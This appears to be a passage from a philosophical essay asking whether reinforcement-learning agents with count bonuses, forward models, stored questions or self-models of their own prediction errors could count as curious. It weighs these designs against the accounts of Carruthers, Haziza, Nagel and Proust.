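Rashid and colleagues found that, in a maze with a reward only at the goal, a program failed to find the goal when it used counts only to calculate rewards, but succeeded when it also used them to choose actions, with nothing else changed. Their full program also adds the count-based bonus when it estimates what the next state offers, so a junction with an untried door can attract the agent from further down the corridor.

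This change does most to make the learner count as curious on Haziza's looser reading, because the learner can now detect that it has never tried door B and act to find out what the door brings. The learner also comes closer to being curious on Carruthers's motoric theory, because its ignorance now attracts it to the door before it finds out.

But the count still measures visits, and the learner may know all about a room after one visit. Dayan and Sejnowski's *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control* divides the problem into a statistical model of uncertainty and a way of turning that uncertainty into exploration. The learner now has the second part, but its visit count is only a crude model of uncertainty.

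A better version would store a range of plausible average rewards for each door. Suppose the range for an untried door has a standard deviation of 1. If the reward also varies from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 1, the standard formula for bell-shaped distributions gives an uncertainty of 1/√(N + 1) after N visits, which is the bonus in the table. If the reward's standard deviation is only 0.1, one visit reduces the uncertainty to 0.10. The count-based bonus would take a hundred visits to fall that far.

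Erasing what this learner knew about door B would widen the range and make the door attractive again, whereas erasing the simple learner's values did not raise its bonuses. The range is therefore a much better candidate than the count for a signal that means *not known*.

### Predicting what an action will reveal

So far the learner is uncertain only about rewards. To be uncertain about the room itself, it needs a forward model that predicts what is behind each door. The learner rewarded for surprise had a small predictor of this kind, but the predictor affected only its reward. Suppose the learner can now consult the predictor before it acts, and is rewarded for information gain instead of surprise.

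With two possible rooms and the prediction rule from the lamp example, finding either room behind an untried door B would change the learner's estimate for that door by 0.21 bits. The learner can calculate this without opening the door. For door A, which has led to the same room 99 times, the expected gain is less than 0.0001 bits. The learner picks door B because it predicts that it will learn something there. It also doesn't get stuck at a door that leads to either room at random, because the expected gain there soon falls close to zero.

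This meets one of Goupil and Proust's requirements, a prediction of how much there is to learn. It also fits the motoric theory, which holds that investigating seems attractive and learning is rewarding. According to Nagel, an agent could pursue surprise by repeating the kinds of action that have surprised it before or, more strategically, by anticipating that it doesn't know what an action will lead to. The earlier learner could do only the first.

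A forward model doesn't produce exploration by itself and can even discourage it. One planning program learned a route through a maze, and after 3,000 steps a shorter route opened. The program never found it, because its model contained no shorter route and planning with that model only reinforced the old one. A version called Dyna-Q+ did find the shorter route. It records how long ago it last tried each action, and during planning it adds a bonus to the simulated reward for actions it hasn't tried in a long time.

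The learner is now model-based in the reinforcement-learning sense, because it uses predictions about rooms to choose doors. Nagel cites the neuroscientist Peter Dayan, who compares model-free control to commands and model-based control to statements of fact. The simple learner stored something like "take door B", whereas this one can store the fact that door B leads to a cupboard. Unlike the simple learner, it can therefore know the answer to a question about the room.

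### Representing alternatives and settling between them

The forward model already gives probabilities to two different rooms, but the learner uses them only to score each door, so they don't show that it has a question in mind. On the questioning account, finding the answer should end the search, however the learner finds it.

Suppose the learner faces two new doors, C and D, and knows that one leads to a staircase and the other to a cupboard. We add a store that holds both possibilities, *staircase behind C* and *staircase behind D*, and reward the learner for ruling one out. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the store contains 1 bit of uncertainty, and opening either door removes all of it. If the learner opens C and finds the cupboard, it knows that the staircase is behind D and has no reason to open D. The learner that consulted a count would still give D a bonus of 1 because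 it is untried, and would go through it.

This learner comes much closer to having a motivating state whose content is a question. Carruthers could say that the learner needs no question and stops because its ignorance signal has faded. But the signal fades at the right time only because the program stores the two possibilities and how they are connected. The program is small enough that we can check this by deleting the connection, after which the learner would treat door D as unknown.

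The store also helps with the deadly box, which a person can be curious about while leaving it shut. Suppose settling the question is worth 1 and opening either door today brings a penalty of 5. The learner leaves both doors shut because opening one has a net value of −4. The question stays in the store and keeps its value of 1, so the learner will open a door if the penalty falls to 0.5. The simple learner couldn't do this because its table mixed the two kinds of reward.

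To count as curious on Haziza's account, the learner must also be rewarded for ruling out a possibility, whether or not it can use the answer.

The simple learner also differs from an animal in where its alternatives come from. A chimpanzee watching a fight has learned from experience who might win, whereas in this example the programmer typed in the staircase and the cupboard. The learner could build its own list from rooms it has visited, but the list would leave out any kind of room it had never seen. The list would need an extra entry for "none of these", which would work much like Carruthers's NOT KNOWN accumulator. A learner with questions about new things may therefore need an ignorance signal as well.

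### A model of its own prediction failures

The simple learner can be uncertain about rooms and rewards, but it has no separate record of where its predictions tend to fail. The agent in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) keeps such a record. It moves around a simulated room ten metres square containing one or two objects, such as a cone or a cylinder. It sees through a camera and can push or twist any object in view and within two metres. It receives no outside reward.

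The agent has two main neural networks. In one version, the first network, the *world-model*, receives images from before and after an action and infers what the action was. The second, the *self-model*, receives the two latest images and a proposed action, and predicts the world-model's errors over the next few steps. At each step, the program draws 1,000 possible actions at random and the self-model scores them. The agent then picks one at random, with actions that have larger predicted errors more likely to be chosen.

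Both networks learn while the agent explores. The program adjusts the world-model to reduce its errors, and uses those same errors to correct the self-model's predictions. As the world-model improves at something, the self-model learns to predict fewer errors there, and the agent moves on to something harder.

At first the agent behaved as if choosing at random. The world-model's prediction errors fell as it learned how the agent's own movements changed the view. Then they rose, because the agent had started to seek out objects, which were harder to predict. When there were two objects, the agent later began bringing them together and playing with both, but only when the self-model predicted 40 steps ahead rather than five.

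The table compares this agent with two others in rooms with one object. The first acted at random. The second had a self-model, but the part of its world-model that processes images was fixed at its random starting settings.

| | Random actions | Self-model | Self-model, fixed image processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent with an object in reach | 0.4% | 61% | 48% |
| Accuracy in working out the force it had applied | 42% | 51% | 33% |
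| Accuracy in telling the 16 shapes apart | 12% | 29% | 22% |

The agents never had to name shapes, so Haber and colleagues got the results in the last row by training a simple classifier on what the networks had learned. The self-model led the agent to experiences that taught it more about objects than random movement did. But the third agent also spent nearly half its time with objects and was worse than the random one at working out the force, so an agent can seek out situations where it fails without learning much from them.

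The self-model predicts errors, including some that are impossible to correct. If the agent presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it is pressed, so the agent can't tell from the images how much force it used. An agent that seeks errors could keep pressing. Haber and colleagues tried a second version that predicts features of the next image, following Pathak and colleagues, but they say it was unclear whether this fully solved the problem.

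To have a useful self-model, the simple learner would need either to generalise across doors or to start with a high predicted error for each one. Adding another table wouldn't be enough, because the predicted error for door B would start at an arbitrary number. If that number were 0, the learner would predict no errors at door B and never try it, which is the original problem again. The networks of Haber and colleagues can generalise from one image to another, so their self-model can predict errors for an object the agent hasn't touched.

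With a self-model, the learner would come close to what Proust calls procedural metacognition. It would monitor its own predictions and improve that monitoring by comparing the errors it expected with the errors it made, a process similar to her internal reinforcement. It would still lack the conscious feelings that she considers part of metacognition.

A learner with a self-model would not satisfy the demanding reading of the desire-to-know account. The self-model's output represents an expected error, but nothing in the agent classifies that error as a case of not knowing. To classify it that way, the agent would presumably need a representation it could also use in other cases, such as recognising that another agent has seen behind the door and knows what is there.

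### Whether the function belongs to the designer

Carruthers's argument that a cat's signal represents ignorance depends on what *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* calls the signal's "sustaining function". Evolution and learning keep the signal because of what it does for the cat. A program's signal persists because a programmer wants it there, so one could object that its function belongs to the programmer, just as a fuel light's function belongs to the people who make and drive the car.

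The experiment by Haber and colleagues gives this objection some support. With one object in the room, the agent's self-model predicted only whether the error would exceed a fixed threshold. The researchers tuned that threshold to make the agent attend to objects, setting it above nearly all errors about the agent's own movements and below nearly all errors about objects. The agent's interest in objects therefore came partly from the researchers.

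However, animals don't choose what they start with either. Nagel suggests that what designers build into a program and what genes build into an animal could both count as innate knowledge. People bred bloodhounds for tracking, but a bloodhound's sense of smell still belongs to the dog.

A better reply is that although the programmer decides there will be a self-model, training determines which images it associates with large errors. Those associations survive because they correctly predicted the agent's failures. Nagel also mentions the philosopher Cameron Buckner's theory that a representation's content is what it would come to indicate if the agent kept correcting it. On that theory, the self-model can be about the agent's errors whatever the programmer intended. This reply works for the self-model and the range of plausible rewards, because experience corrects both, but not for the visit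 count, which goes up by one whatever the learner gets wrong.

Someone could still object that a signal has a function for an agent only if it benefits the agent. Investigating strange things may help a cat live longer, but the learner gains nothing from knowing what is behind door B except a number the programmer calls a reward. This objection would apply less to a robot that had to find its own power supply, because exploring could keep it running.

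### Whether a self-model represents a self

Haber and colleagues say the self-model represents "the agent's awareness of its own internal state". *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018) uses a plainer name for a network with the same task and a very similar design, calling it a "loss model", after the technical term for a measure of error. Few readers would attribute self-awareness to an agent just because it had a loss model.

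An engineer could connect the network to another robot's world-model and train it on that robot's errors. It would learn in the same way, and nothing in it would represent the change of robot. The network is about the agent's own errors only because an engineer connected it to the agent's world-model.

The demanding view requires more than this, because a creature that thinks *I don't know* must in some way represent the ignorance as its own. The other accounts require less. A cat's ignorance signal also concerns the cat only because it occurs in that cat's brain, and Carruthers doesn't require the cat to have a concept of itself. Haber and colleagues suggest that, in rooms with other agents, a self-model would also have to predict what those agents do. An agent that tracked both its own errors and another agent's, and acted differently on each, would more plausibly count as representing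 itself.

### Whether a reward learner wants anything

Every account treats curiosity as a motivating state, whether a desire, a feeling or an urge. Someone may deny that a reward learner has any such state. Programmers use "reward" to mean a number that changes other numbers, and once training has finished, a program can go on acting exactly as before without any reward.

This is a reasonable doubt about the simple learner. Suppose door B is worth 0.50 and door A 0.10, and the programmer sets the novelty bonus to zero. Apart from any random choices, the learner will go through door B three more times, while its value falls to 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. Its choices depend on past rewards from the room, so they look more like habit than desire. By contrast, Nagel notes that a chimpanzee that has drunk a lot of juice may stop trying to get more.

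The learner with a forward model, by contrast, works out what it would learn behind each door and what learning is currently worth to it. If learning stopped being worth anything, it would lose its preference for door B on the next trial. The learner with a store of questions is also pulled toward answers with a certain strength. Other rewards can outweigh that pull, and getting an answer removes it. Haziza uses these features, among others, to argue that curiosity is a desire. Anyone who accepts his argument for people has some reason to accept that this learner has something like a desire.

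Some people will not accept that such features are enough, because they think wanting requires feeling or a living body with needs, and no change described here supplies either. A similar dispute exists about knowledge. Nagel discusses Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who argue that such programs don't literally learn, because knowing something requires being able to justify it explicitly. She replies, borrowing a point from Buckner, that by this standard children don't really learn to walk or talk.

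A similar reply works against the claim that wanting requires the ability to reflect on one's wants, since that would mean infants want nothing. But infants presumably do feel, so the reply doesn't work against the claim that wanting requires feeling.
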